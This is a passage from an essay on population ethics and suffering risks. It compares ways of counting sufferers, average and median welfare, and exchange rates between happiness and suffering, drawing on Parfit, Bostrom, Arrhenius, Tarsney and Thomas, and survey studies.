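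If all the people live during the same 80 years and the animals' births are evenly spread over that period, the count by time also gives the share of sufferers on any given day. A count by head better suits someone who thinks every individual, however short-lived, has an equal claim to a good life.

### What a weight means

A weight of one hundredth could mean the animals feel things a hundredth as intensely as people do. It could also mean their suffering matters less even when it is just as intense. McMahan discusses the idea that the strength of our reasons to prevent suffering depends on the victim's moral status. Someone could accept this and still think the animal is in as much pain as a person would be.

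The weight might instead stand for a 1% chance that the animals feel anything. Ng describes how a frog's brain makes it swallow small moving objects, so it may starve when surrounded by insects that keep still. Ng warns against inferring from such mechanical-looking behaviour that the animals have no consciousness, since much human behaviour is hard-wired too. With the weight read as a probability, the share by time is 19% if the animals can feel and zero if they can't, so 0.24% isn't the share in either case. The average of the two, weighted by probability, is about 0.19%.

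Anyone who weights by intensity also has to avoid counting duration twice, because the table already includes duration in the years. A report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities keeps intensity and duration separate. A broken leg could be said to cause strong pain because the pain lasts so long, but the report doesn't use "intensity" in that sense.

But calendar time may not be the right measure of duration. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* considers whether small animals with a fast metabolism, or future digital persons, might experience time very differently from humans. If a week felt a little over four times as long to the animals in the example as it does to a person, they would account for half of all felt time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on its objective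 duration or on how long it feels.

### Identical copies

Suppose there are 1,000 different digital minds, 990 happy and ten miserable, and someone runs one of the miserable minds on a million computers instead of one. Each copy has the same virtual surroundings, so all the copies go through exactly the same states. The share of minds that are miserable rises from 1% to 99.9% if every copy counts, but stays at 1% if identical copies count as one.

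Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that every copy of a brain has its own experience. He calls this thesis "Duplication" and its denial "Unification". If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain. Torturing someone would be less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state existed elsewhere. And if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists already, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

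Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. In a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, some observers will misread the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. A reading is still good evidence because far more observers get the correct one. But if identical experiences count only once, there are about as many experiences of wrong readings as of correct ones.

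Some of these arguments show only that Unification would be inconvenient, not that it is false. Bostrom anticipates this objection and suggests that the meaning of the two theses may partly lie in what they imply for ethics and knowledge. He also argues more directly that, if Unification were true, a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that had never occurred anywhere else, and stop at 10:34 because its next state had already occurred in a distant galaxy. It is hard to believe that experience depends on such remote events. The only explicit opinion Bostrom could find on the matter, from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, favoured Unification.

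Even under Duplication, spare parts don't always add a mind. If an engineer doubles each component of a computer but the signals from each pair merge at every step, Bostrom says there is still one mind, because the two halves can't compute independently. There are two minds if the engineer completely insulates the halves from each other. Bostrom thinks a system with unreliable components could produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. A pain that existed in a quantity of 0.3 would feel exactly like a whole one, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

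### Infinitely many minds

If a universe contains infinitely many happy minds and infinitely many miserable ones, the share of sufferers can depend on the order in which they are counted. Alternating happy and miserable minds gives 50%, while counting nine happy minds for each miserable one gives 10%. Both counts go on forever and include every mind.

*Population ethics in an infinite universe* argues for a kind of average over space and time. Roughly, this is the value that the average within a finite region approaches as the region grows. Calculating a share this way gives a natural order for counting minds, although moving the same minds to different places could still change the result. If people can affect only finitely many minds, counting only those avoids the problem.

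### Which choices also change the amount of suffering

In the example with people and animals, the animals live through 1.9 × 10¹¹ bad years whether the share is 99.9% or 19%. Some of the other choices do change the amount of suffering.

| Choice | Does the amount of suffering change? |
|---|---|
| Affected minds or all minds | No |
| Lives counted by head or by length | No |
| Order of counting in an infinite population | No |
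| Whole lives or moments | Yes, if good lives contain bad moments |
| Calendar time or felt time | Yes, if pain that feels longer is more pain |
| Weighting by intensity of feeling | Yes |
| Weighting by moral status | No, only how much it matters |
| Identical copies counted once or separately | Yes |

The animal that lived for ten days contributes no suffering if we count whole lives, because its life is good overall, but it contributes 20 units if we count days. Counting moments never gives a smaller amount of suffering than counting lives, because good moments cancel bad ones when we count a life as a whole. How we count copies can make a much larger difference. If the ten miserable digital minds are equally miserable, running one of them on a million computers multiplies the total suffering by about 100,000 under Duplication and leaves it unchanged under Unification.

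## Average and median welfare within one future

People who agree on which minds to count can still describe the same future with very different figures, depending on whether they use the average or the median. In the small future of the running example, average welfare is +4.9 and median welfare is +10. If the welfare of its ten sufferers drops from −500 to −1,500 each, the average falls to −5.1 while the median stays at +10.

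The median can also be negative while the average is positive. If 510 minds live at −1 and 490 at +10, the median is −1 and the average is +4.39. Most minds in this future suffer, but only mildly. Their suffering totals 510 units, about a tenth of what the ten miserable minds endure in the original future.

### What moves each figure

Any change in one mind's welfare changes the average. If one of 1,000 minds loses a unit of welfare, the average falls by 0.001, whether that mind is flourishing or in agony. Prioritarians would object to this equal treatment because, as Sotala and Gloor explain, they hold that a given improvement matters more the worse off the person receiving it is.

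A new mind also changes the average, raising it if the mind's welfare is above the current average and lowering it if below. Someone who joins the small future at +4 has a good life but slightly lowers the average, which was +4.9.

The median depends only on the middle of the ranking. With an even number of minds, it is halfway between the welfare levels of the two middle minds. In the small future, 489 of the happy minds could fall to −500, where ten already are, without changing the median. If two more fell to −500, the median would drop from +10 to −500, but those two would lower the average by only about one unit.

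| Future with 1,000 minds | Share of sufferers | Median | Average | Amount of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 990 at +10, 10 at −500 | 1% | +10 | +4.9 | 5,000 |
| Deeper agony: 990 at +10, 10 at −1,500 | 1% | +10 | −5.1 | 15,000 |
| Unhappy majority: 490 at +10, 510 at −1 | 51% | −1 | +4.39 | 510 |
| Many neutral lives: 501 at +10, 389 at 0, 110 at −1 | 11% | +10 | +4.9 | 110 |

The future with many neutral lives has eleven times as many sufferers as the original but only about a forty-fifth of the suffering. The two futures have the same population, average welfare and median welfare, so nobody could tell them apart using those figures alone.

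A negative average sets a lower limit on total suffering. If 1,000 minds average −5.1, they must have at least 5,100 units of suffering between them, and more if any of them are happy. The actual total in the table is 15,000. A positive average sets no such limit, since every mind might be at exactly that level. A negative median means that at least half of all minds suffer, but they might all be barely below neutral.

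### Majorities and neutral lives

Apart from exact ties, median welfare is negative when more than half of all minds have welfare below zero, meaning that the unhappy outnumber the happy and the neutral combined. Sotala and Gloor's condition for a "net suffering outcome" is similar but requires only that the unhappy outnumber the happy.

Any outcome with a negative median is therefore a net suffering outcome, again leaving aside exact ties. A net suffering outcome has a negative median only if the unhappy outnumber the happy by more than the number of neutral lives. With 40 unhappy, 30 neutral and 30 happy people, as in the earlier example, the difference is only 10, so the median is zero. With 51 unhappy, 10 neutral and 39 happy, the difference is 12, so the median is negative.

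The median also depends on whom we count. Suppose the 30 neutral individuals are like the creatures Ng imagined, which perceive the world but never feel good or bad. If we leave them out, 40 of the remaining 70 are unhappy and the median falls below zero. Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones by 40 to 30 whether or not we include the neutral individuals, which is a point in favour of Sotala and Gloor's count.

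Their scale counts every life as +1, 0 or −1, which makes these tests look more alike than they are. Average welfare on this scale is the number of happy lives minus the number of unhappy ones, divided by the population, so it is negative exactly when the unhappy outnumber the happy. If nobody is neutral, the average and the median are both negative exactly when most people are unhappy.

The agreement disappears when the real welfare levels in the table are used. The scale gives the future with the unhappy majority an average of −0.02 instead of +4.39, and the future with deeper agony an average of +0.98 instead of −5.1. Both signs are wrong because, on this scale, every unhappy life is as bad as every happy life is good.

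The scale would be a reasonable shortcut if good and bad lives were about equally intense. But people who worry about s-risks are often thinking of minds in extreme agony, and in that case counting good and bad lives can give a badly wrong estimate of average welfare.

### Suffering per head

In an online discussion of s-risks, one commenter proposed dividing total suffering by the population. The commenter argued that total suffering naturally grows with the population, so suffering per head better indicates how severe the suffering is. This measure would also give more weight to a small group suffering a lot than to a large group suffering a little.

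If a population grows tenfold and everyone's life stays the same, the number of headaches also grows tenfold, but it would be odd to conclude that the society was treating its members worse. Someone comparing how two civilisations treat their members therefore has good reason to divide by population.

The claim about small and large groups is true only when each group is a whole population. Ten minds at −500 then suffer more per head than 500 minds at −10. Within a population of 1,000, either group adds 5,000 units of suffering, or five per head averaged over everyone. The commenter noticed that the measure misses how suffering is distributed within a population, but didn't consider this a good enough reason to go back to totals.

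Another commenter replied that the proposal resembles average utilitarianism and shares one of its problems. In a world where everybody is being tortured, someone could reduce suffering per head by creating more people and torturing them slightly less. If 1,000 minds have a welfare of −100 and another 1,000 join them at −90, suffering per head falls from 100 to 95, but total suffering rises from 100,000 to 190,000 and nobody is better off.

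Adding a suffering mind can also reduce suffering per head in a mostly happy world. In the original small future, suffering per head is 5, so adding a mind at −4 lowers it slightly. Average welfare avoids this problem here because it includes the happiness of the other 990 minds. It is +4.9, so adding a mind at −4 lowers it. But when average welfare is already negative, as in the torture world, adding a mind with negative welfare above the average raises it.

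The second commenter thought prioritarianism a better home for the intuition that severe suffering should matter more. Suppose, for instance, that each unit of suffering below −100 counts three times. Ten minds at −500 then contribute 13,000 weighted units, and 500 minds at −10 contribute 5,000. The severe suffering gets its extra weight, and more sufferers still make the outcome worse. (The same commenter used an example about pinpricks to argue against counting only suffering.)

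### More people, slightly milder agony

Parfit (1984) had made a stronger version of this objection in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined two ways history might end. In Hell One, the final generation is just ten innocent people, who each spend fifty years in agony. In Hell Two, it is ten million innocent people, who each suffer equally intense agony for one day less.

Fifty years is about 18,000 days, so each person in Hell Two suffers roughly 0.005% less. Hell Two contains nearly a million times as much suffering in total. Yet its average welfare is slightly higher, and so is its median, because everyone within each hell suffers equally. The share of sufferers in the last generation is 100% in both hells.

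Parfit agrees that Hell One is worse in one respect, since each person there suffers a little more. But he thinks the vast increase in the sum of suffering outweighs that. He says that anyone who denies this must claim that additional suffering stops mattering once there is enough of it. He finds this very implausible, because one more person in extreme agony is just as bad however many others are already in agony.

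This doesn't rule out giving average welfare some weight. Parfit concludes that even someone who accepts an averaging principle must add the separate claim that it is always bad if there is more suffering in lives not worth living. Anyone who adds that claim can't use the average alone to decide whether a future is a catastrophe.

The example depends on averaging over only the last generation. If earlier generations count too, Hell Two can easily have the worse average. Suppose 10¹¹ people lived before, with average welfare of zero, and fifty years of agony counts as −1,000 welfare. The ten people in Hell One then lower the average across history by a ten-millionth of a unit, and the ten million in Hell Two lower it by about a tenth.

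But Parfit also objects to averaging welfare over all of history. Whether it would be good to have a child would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since their welfare affects whether the child would raise or lower the average. He thinks research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether to have a child. Averaging only over those who live after a decision avoids this problem, but then killing everyone except the best-off would count as an improvement.

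Parfit also describes a Hell Three, where most people have lives much worse than nothing and the exceptions are the sadistic tyrants who torment them. The tyrants truthfully promise that if their victims have children, the children will suffer slightly less. Parfit says that the average principle implies the victims ought to have these children.

Adding people who suffer slightly less than the existing victims raises average welfare only if the new people's welfare is above the existing average, which includes the tyrants. Suppose 990 victims live at −100 and ten tyrants at +50, which gives an average of −98.5. If the victims have 1,000 children who live at −95, the average rises to −96.75. If the children live at −99, they are still better off than their parents, but the average falls to −98.75 because the tyrants' pleasure had already raised it above −99.

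The median rises even without that, from −100 to −99 if the children's welfare is −99, and to −95 if it is −95. A person who wanted the highest median would approve of having the children in either case, even though this would roughly double the number of sufferers.

### When a few sufferers seem better than many happy people

Average welfare can mislead in happy worlds too. Suppose 1,000 minds all live at +10, and someone can add either 1,000 minds at +8 or ten minds at −50, without affecting anyone else. Adding the happy minds lowers the average to +9, while adding the miserable ones lowers it only to about +9.4. Anyone who ranks outcomes by average welfare must therefore prefer to create the ten miserable minds.

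Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, uses the name Sadistic Conclusion for the claim that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare, even when the original population is unaffected. His main target is a compromise that Ng proposed between total and average utilitarianism. Ng multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population. An additional life raises this number a good deal in a small population but hardly at all in a very large one, where only the average matters.

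In Arrhenius's example, Ng's theory multiplies average welfare by 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three. The world starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at +1 gives an average of 34 and a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives an average of 49.5 and a value of about 94, so adding the unhappy person is better under Ng's theory.

The median produces a more extreme version of this problem. If we again start with 1,000 minds at +10, adding 999 minds at −1,000,000 leaves the median at +10, but adding 1,001 minds at +9.9 lowers it to +9.9. Someone who went by the median would have to choose to add the 999 minds in extreme agony.

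Averages still appeal to population ethicists because they avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism leads to this conclusion, which is that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with a very high quality of life. Arrhenius argues that the alternatives to averages have problems too, because any theory that ranks populations by welfare alone and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive consequences. Still, a measure that can favour adding misery over adding happiness is a particularly bad choice for identifying suffering catastrophes.

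### A large background changes the average view

Most of these examples involve worlds that contain nobody else. But if the background population is large enough, then on the average view, the value of adding a group depends on its size times the gap between its average welfare and the background average, by Tarsney and Thomas's formula.

If Parfit's hells are in a universe with an enormous background population whose average welfare is zero, Hell Two lowers the overall average nearly a million times as much as Hell One, which matches Parfit's judgment. The children in Hell Three also lower the average, because their welfare of −95 is far below zero. An average utilitarian in that universe would respond to the number of sufferers almost exactly as a total utilitarian does.

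Whether this helps in practice depends on the size of the real background. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, conservatively assuming that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. That is far more than the present human population, but far fewer than the minds in a future with 10³⁵ of them. The background might be larger than even such a future if there are civilisations throughout the universe, since at least 99% of it appears to be out of humanity's reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this, and call the existence of such civilisations entirely speculative.

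In their example, 10¹⁰ people are alive now with average welfare of +1, and there is a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe that would prevent another 10¹⁷ people from living at +2. They ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to make the catastrophe less likely. The table uses their results to show how much the risk must fall for an average utilitarian who maximises expected value to accept a loss of 0.02 units of welfare per living person.

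| Background population (average welfare zero) | Reduction in risk that justifies the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 |
| 10¹³ | 5 in a million |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |

The number of future people hardly matters to an average utilitarian if there is no background population, but with 10²⁰ background minds it matters about as much as it does on a view that adds up welfare. Tarsney and Thomas say that most of this analysis also applies, with the sign reversed, if the future people would be worse off than average. So if the background population is large, an average utilitarian should care a great deal about how many minds a suffering catastrophe would affect.

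This makes average utilitarianism more practical than it first looks, but its verdicts still depend, oddly, on the welfare of strangers. If the background population consists mainly of small, short-lived animals, its average welfare may be slightly below zero. If that average is −1, creating 10²⁵ minds at −0.5 would raise the overall average, even though every one of them would have a bad life.

A happy background causes the opposite problem. With a background average of +5, adding 1,000 minds at +4 counts as a loss of 1,000 units, while adding ten minds at −90 counts as a loss of 950, so the ten miserable minds again look like the better addition. For any population in misery, there is a happy population that would be worse to add to some background. Tarsney and Thomas call this Strong Sadistic Addition and show that average utilitarianism also has a counterpart of the Repugnant Conclusion.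 They find these implications nearly as counterintuitive as the originals.

Averaging only over minds whose lives are still to come avoids most of the background. This is sensible for describing a future, but it can go wrong as a rule for making choices. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, one agent (call her Ann) must create either a person at welfare 0 who lives now or a person at −1 who lives later. Another agent, Ben, will then create either three people at +5 or one at +6, also living later. Each wants the highest average welfare among the people in their own future.

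If Ann creates the neutral person, that person's life will be over when Ben decides, so he will create the one person at +6. Ann's average is then 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will create the three people at +5, because the larger group raises the average more, and Ann's average is 3.5. She therefore creates the miserable person. Both agents would have preferred the neutral person and the three at +5 to this outcome, since that combination gives Ann an average of 3.75 and Ben an average of 5.

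### Could the median measure value?

The median is a much worse guide to value than the average. Suppose 1,000 minds are all at +10, and a policy pushes 499 of them down to −500 and lifts the other 501 to +11. The median rises by one unit, while the average falls to about −244. Someone who cared only about the median would rarely have reason to prevent harm to a minority.

The median's main advantage is that it requires less information. In their review *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) classify rules for combining individual evaluations into an overall ranking, partly by the comparisons between people that each rule requires. Some rules require knowing only who is better off than whom, while others, including adding up welfare, require knowing by how much.

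Suppose an observer knows that ten minds in the small future are below neutral and the other 990 are above it, but can't say how far. The choice between labelling the sufferers' level −500 or −1,500 would be arbitrary, because both labels keep everyone in the same order. Yet the average is +4.9 with the first label and −5.1 with the second, so its sign depends on an arbitrary choice. The median is positive with both, which is a real advantage because nobody can currently measure welfare to the nearest unit. The amount of suffering, like the average, depends on the label.

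However, a rule can protect the worst-off without using units of welfare. Leximin compares the worst-off person in each of two outcomes and ranks the outcome where that person fares better higher. If there is a tie, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on. d'Aspremont and Gevers define it formally using only comparisons of welfare levels. Leximin ranks the future with deeper agony below the original. So the median's insensitivity to a suffering minority comes from its focus on the middle rank, not from a lack of information about units.

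Leximin isn't a good way to identify suffering catastrophes either. The standard version compares outcomes for a fixed set of people. Extending it to Parfit's hells by comparing the worst-off person in each would rank Hell One as worse, because its inhabitants suffer for one more day.

As a compromise, some rules give every rank some weight, but more to the worse-off. Tarsney and Thomas discuss one that multiplies the worst-off person's welfare by a fraction, the second-worst-off person's by the fraction squared, the third's by the fraction cubed, and so on. With a fraction of 0.9, the original small future scores about −2,900, so the ten sufferers easily outweigh the 990 happy minds.

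But the weights add up to nine however many minds there are. In the large future, with 10¹⁶ minds at −500, the sufferers carry nearly all of this weight, and the score is about −4,500. The amount of suffering has grown 10¹⁵-fold, but the score has less than doubled. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore doesn't ensure that a measure responds to how many of them there are.

### Where the two figures help

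When the number of minds is fixed, average and total welfare always rank outcomes the same way. Hell Three and the Sadistic Conclusion both involve adding people, so a government deciding how to treat its existing citizens could use the average without running into either problem. It would still need to decide whether to give the worst-off more weight.

Average welfare is also the expected welfare of someone with an equal chance of living each life in a future. John Harsanyi, one of the few defenders of average utilitarianism whom Tarsney and Thomas list, reasoned about impartial choice in roughly this way. In the future with deeper agony, such a person would have a 99% chance of a life at +10 and a 1% chance of one at −1,500. The median is +10, the likely outcome, while the average also takes the small chance of −1,500 into account.

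The average and median together can sometimes show that a future contains suffering even when both are positive. In the original small future, the median is +10, so the better-off 500 minds have at least 5,000 units of welfare between them. Total welfare is only 4,900, so the other 500 must add up to −100 or less, and some of them must be below neutral. The same reasoning works whenever the median is positive and the average is less than half of it. The test is weak, though, because here it proves only that there are at least 100 units of suffering, although the future contains 5,000.

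## How large a happy majority must be to outweigh a suffering minority

Whether a future is good on balance depends on the exchange rate, r, the number of units of happiness that make up for one unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor, in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, call this a "normative exchange rate" because it depends on a person's values. Some people think that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering, so for them r doesn't exist. Anyone else weighing a happy majority against a suffering minority needs a value for r, or at least a range.

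### The break-even share

As before, s is the share of sufferers, d is how far below zero the average sufferer lives, and h is how far above zero the average happy mind lives. If nobody is neutral, N minds have N × (1 − s) × h units of happiness and N × s × d units of suffering between them. It takes r units of happiness to cancel each unit of suffering, so the future is good on balance if

(1 − s) × h > r × s × d

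which is the same as

s < h ÷ (h + r × d)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. N has cancelled out, unlike in the absolute test for s-risks, so a larger population amplifies how good or bad a future is but can't change whether it is good or bad.

| Exchange rate (r) | Break-even share if suffering and happiness are equally intense | Break-even share if suffering is fifty times as intense |
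|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 2% |
| 3 | 25% | about 0.7% |
| 100 | just under 1% | about 0.02% |
| 10¹⁰ | about 1 in 10¹⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10¹¹ |

The right-hand column applies to the small future in the running example, where happy minds live at +10 and sufferers at −500. In that future, 1% of minds suffer, so it is good on balance if r is 1 and bad if r is 3. It breaks even when r is 1.98, because 5,000 units of suffering multiplied by 1.98 equals the 9,900 units of happiness.

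If some minds are neutral, it is easier to count the happy minds needed to outweigh each sufferer, which is r × d ÷ h. The future Althaus and Gloor describe, with 10²⁵ unhappy and 10³⁵ happy beings, is bad on balance only if one sufferer outweighs about ten billion happy minds. Even if the sufferers felt a million times as bad as the others felt good, r would still have to exceed 10,000.

### Classical, weighted and prioritarian verdicts

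Classical utilitarians set r at 1, so for them Althaus and Gloor's future is enormously good, and almost as good as it would be without the unhappy beings. But in the running example, they would call the future bad if more than about 2% of its minds were in agony, even with a happy majority.

An r of 1 means little unless we specify when a unit of happiness is as large as a unit of suffering. One person could say that agony is fifty times as intense as ordinary happiness and that only intensity matters, while another could say that the two are equally intense but suffering matters fifty times as much. They would agree about every future, because only r × d affects the result. Althaus and Gloor note that estimates of the ratio of happiness to suffering seem meaningless without a stated exchange rate. For their discussion, they use one that treats extreme happiness as about as good as extreme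 suffering is bad.

We can separate r from d by using the preferences of whoever has the experiences. If people regard an hour of some pleasure followed by an hour of some pain as neutral overall, we can call the pleasure and the pain equally intense. An r above 1 then means giving suffering more weight than the sufferers do.

Giving suffering extra weight is harder to defend within a single life than between different people, where it may seem fine because the happy people can't compensate those who suffer. Suppose someone is happy 70% of the time and unhappy 30% of the time, with equal intensity. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (an r of 3), the suffering counts for 90 and the happiness for 70, so this would be a bad life even if the person is glad to be alive.

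Anyone who holds a weighted view therefore has to specify whether r applies within lives or only between them. If it applies within lives, it changes who counts as a sufferer. The animal in the earlier example, with nine days at +10 and one at −20, has a good life if r is below 4.5 and a bad one if r is above 4.5. Raising r then both lowers the break-even share and raises the share of sufferers.

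Prioritarians have no fixed r, because they give more weight to the worse-off. Under the earlier rule, each unit of suffering below −100 counts three times. A mind at −50 therefore counts for 50 units, as it would for a classical utilitarian. A mind at −500 counts for 1,300, as if r were 2.6, and one at −1,500 counts for 4,300, as if r were almost 2.9.

By this rule, the small future scores 9,900 − 13,000 = −3,100, so it is bad on balance even though its total welfare is positive. A more typical prioritarian rule would also give more weight to helping someone at +1 than someone at +10, though neither has a bad life. But as long as the weights are finite and each additional happy life adds the same value, enough happy minds can outweigh any number in agony.

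### What survey participants said

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public to make these trade-offs. Three of their nine experiments measured something like r, with US participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

In the first, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 people. Half the participants imagined that some of the 1,000 constantly felt as if they were falling in love, while the rest constantly felt as if someone were torturing them. These participants gave the percentage who would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not to exist. Their average answer was 75.6%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other participants imagined that everyone in the world alternated between the two feelings, and they answered, on average, that people would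 have to be happy 75.0% of the time.

But torture is probably much more intense than falling in love, so these answers could come from classical utilitarians who noticed the difference. The second experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100 to +100 and varied whether the happiness and the suffering were mild or extreme. The third, with 278 people, used mild feelings and stipulated that the happiness and the suffering were equal in intensity. An hour of each would be neutral overall for the people who felt both, and Caviola and colleagues excluded four participants who didn't accept this.

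| Feelings in the imagined world | Average share required to be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love, like torture | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild and equally intense by stipulation | 61.8% | 1.6 |

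The last row is the best evidence that some people weigh suffering more heavily than equally intense happiness. The result was the same among the 83% of participants who said afterwards that they had assumed equal intensity. But the most common answer in this experiment was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so a large minority had an exchange rate of about 1. In the second experiment, only about 20% gave those answers when both feelings were mild. Caviola and colleagues think this may be because some of those participants imagined the suffering as more intense.

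The middle rows are hard to interpret as exchange rates. The instructions gave −1 and +1 as examples of very mild feelings, and −100 and +100 as the most extreme. On those numbers, a classical utilitarian would want a hundred mildly happy people for each extreme sufferer, which means 99% of the population would have to be happy. Participants asked for 82%, which implies an r of less than 0.05. For extreme happiness and mild suffering, a classical utilitarian would need only about 1% of people to be happy. Participants asked for 62%, which implies an r of about 160.

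The question said only "mildly" and "extremely", so participants may have had other numbers in mind. But a single exchange rate roughly fits all four averages only if extreme feelings are about twice as strong as mild ones. This is a guess, but many participants may have picked a majority that sounded comfortable and adjusted it a little, without multiplying numbers of people by intensities.

The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person. In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million neutral people and rated the effect of adding someone at +100 or −100. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, the averages were 5.06 and 3.08, about one point in either direction. Ratings were also symmetrical in another experiment with 369 people, whether the world started out empty or held ten billion neutral people. Other surveys also suggest that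 people give some weight to the happiness of those who don't yet exist. Spears (2022) reports in *Reply to Aaron* that many of his survey participants counted the promise of a good life as a reason to create a child.

People demand a much larger happy majority when they imagine creating the sufferers themselves. In a pilot study, Caviola and colleagues asked participants how many generally happy people a new world would need, alongside ten who generally suffer, before they would push a button to create it. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) reports a median answer of 1,000. That implies a rate of 100 happy people per sufferer and a break-even share of sufferers just under 1%. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* gives the sample as 172 people and suggests that the rate might have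 been higher with larger populations.

Contestabile offers two explanations for the jump from about 3 to 100. Participants may have been following a moral rule against causing harm, or responsibility for the new world may have made them empathise more with its inhabitants. If the first explanation is right, the answers reflect participants' views on when it is acceptable to act more than their views on how good the resulting world would be.

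Caviola and colleagues also describe an older pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, which asked 14 people whether they would push a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would, and all but one of those asked said that no number of others receiving pleasure would be enough. Tomasik surveyed 99 people about a similar trade-off within their own lives. About 45% said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept a minute of extreme suffering, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering, which cites the survey.

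### Applying the rates to people alive today

Contestabile uses Gallup World Poll results to argue that suffering outweighs happiness among people today. In the poll, people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Between 2005 and mid-2011, about 31% of people rated their lives below 5, 26% at 5 and 43% above 5.

If level 5 is neutral and each step away from it is one unit, every hundred people have a total of about 97 units of happiness and 64 units of suffering. These balance at an exchange rate of about 1.5 units of happiness per unit of suffering. Contestabile multiplies the suffering by 1.5 for people at level 4, rising to 3 for people at level 0, and finds that suffering makes up 58.6% of the weighted total. At a flat rate of 1.5, happiness would remain very slightly ahead. So whether happiness outweighs suffering depends on small differences between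 exchange rates that the surveys can't measure very precisely.

The answer depends even more on the neutral level. Contestabile discusses the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that life becomes worth living at perhaps level 1 or 2 of the ladder. If the neutral level is 2, every hundred people have about 339 units of happiness and 6 of suffering, so suffering would outweigh happiness only if r exceeded 57.

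Contestabile replies that MacAskill's neutral level is the point where people prefer living to not existing, and that people may prefer to live even when their suffering outweighs their happiness. He thinks the surveys by Caviola and colleagues concern the balance of happiness and suffering instead. The distinction is reasonable, but those surveys asked when it would be better for a world to exist than not, which seems closer to MacAskill's question.

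The ladder data may also overstate wellbeing. Contestabile notes that the poll tends to miss people who are very ill, homeless or displaced by war, and it leaves out children under 15 and all animals.

### What the answers show about value

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. If half the participants answered 51% and the other half 99%, the average would be 75%, which looks like an exchange rate of 3, even though half of them would have a rate of about 1 and the other half a rate of 99. According to a summary by David Reinstein, an anonymous reviewer for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, similarly objected that an average of different moral positions needn't be anybody's view.

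The other reviewer, Stijn Bruers, thinks the wording of the question may have created the asymmetry. Participants said how many people would have to be happy for a world to be positive, but not how many would have to be unhappy for it to be negative. Someone might require 62% in both cases and consider anything in between neither positive nor negative. That person would treat happiness and suffering symmetrically, but would appear to have an exchange rate of 1.6. Bruers suggests asking the question both ways. This test would be easy to run and might also explain why the ratings for adding one person were symmetrical. Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

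Participants may also have struggled with the arithmetic. The anonymous reviewer points to another experiment, in which two populations had equal total welfare. Only 35% of participants worked this out when the populations were happy, and only 26% when the populations were unhappy.

In the last experiment, 482 people compared civilisations. In one pair, the smaller civilisation had 1,000 people at −100, and the larger had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants leaned towards the larger civilisation, which has a better average but almost twice as much suffering. This is hard to reconcile with their answer to a general question, where they said it is bad for new unhappy people to come into existence even if they are less unhappy than the current average. Participants told to reflect leaned towards the better average less than those told to rely on intuition.

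Surveys like these can show which exchange rates people find natural and how much the wording matters. They can also help predict what a representative government would prioritise, the main use the Center for Reducing Suffering has in mind. Contestabile fairly points out that weighting happiness and suffering equally is itself a moral assumption. But even a perfect survey couldn't show that the public's exchange rate is correct. If most people had said 51%, someone who thought suffering mattered more could still reasonably ask why they were right.

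### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Every finite exchange rate leads to a conclusion that many people find unacceptable. Suppose one world has ten billion people at +100, and another has ten billion people at −500 plus a much larger number at +0.01, whose lives are barely worth living. If r is 1, the second world is better as long as it has more than 6 × 10¹⁴ people at +0.01. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because the second world contains billions of hellish lives as well as the barely good ones in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

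A higher exchange rate only raises the number of barely good lives needed. With an r of 100 the number is about 5 × 10¹⁶, and with an r of 10¹⁰ it is about 5 × 10²⁴. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, traces this kind of result to a property of ordinary numbers. Enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number, however large. If a single number represents the value of each life, enough lives of tiny positive value can outweigh any fixed amount of suffering.

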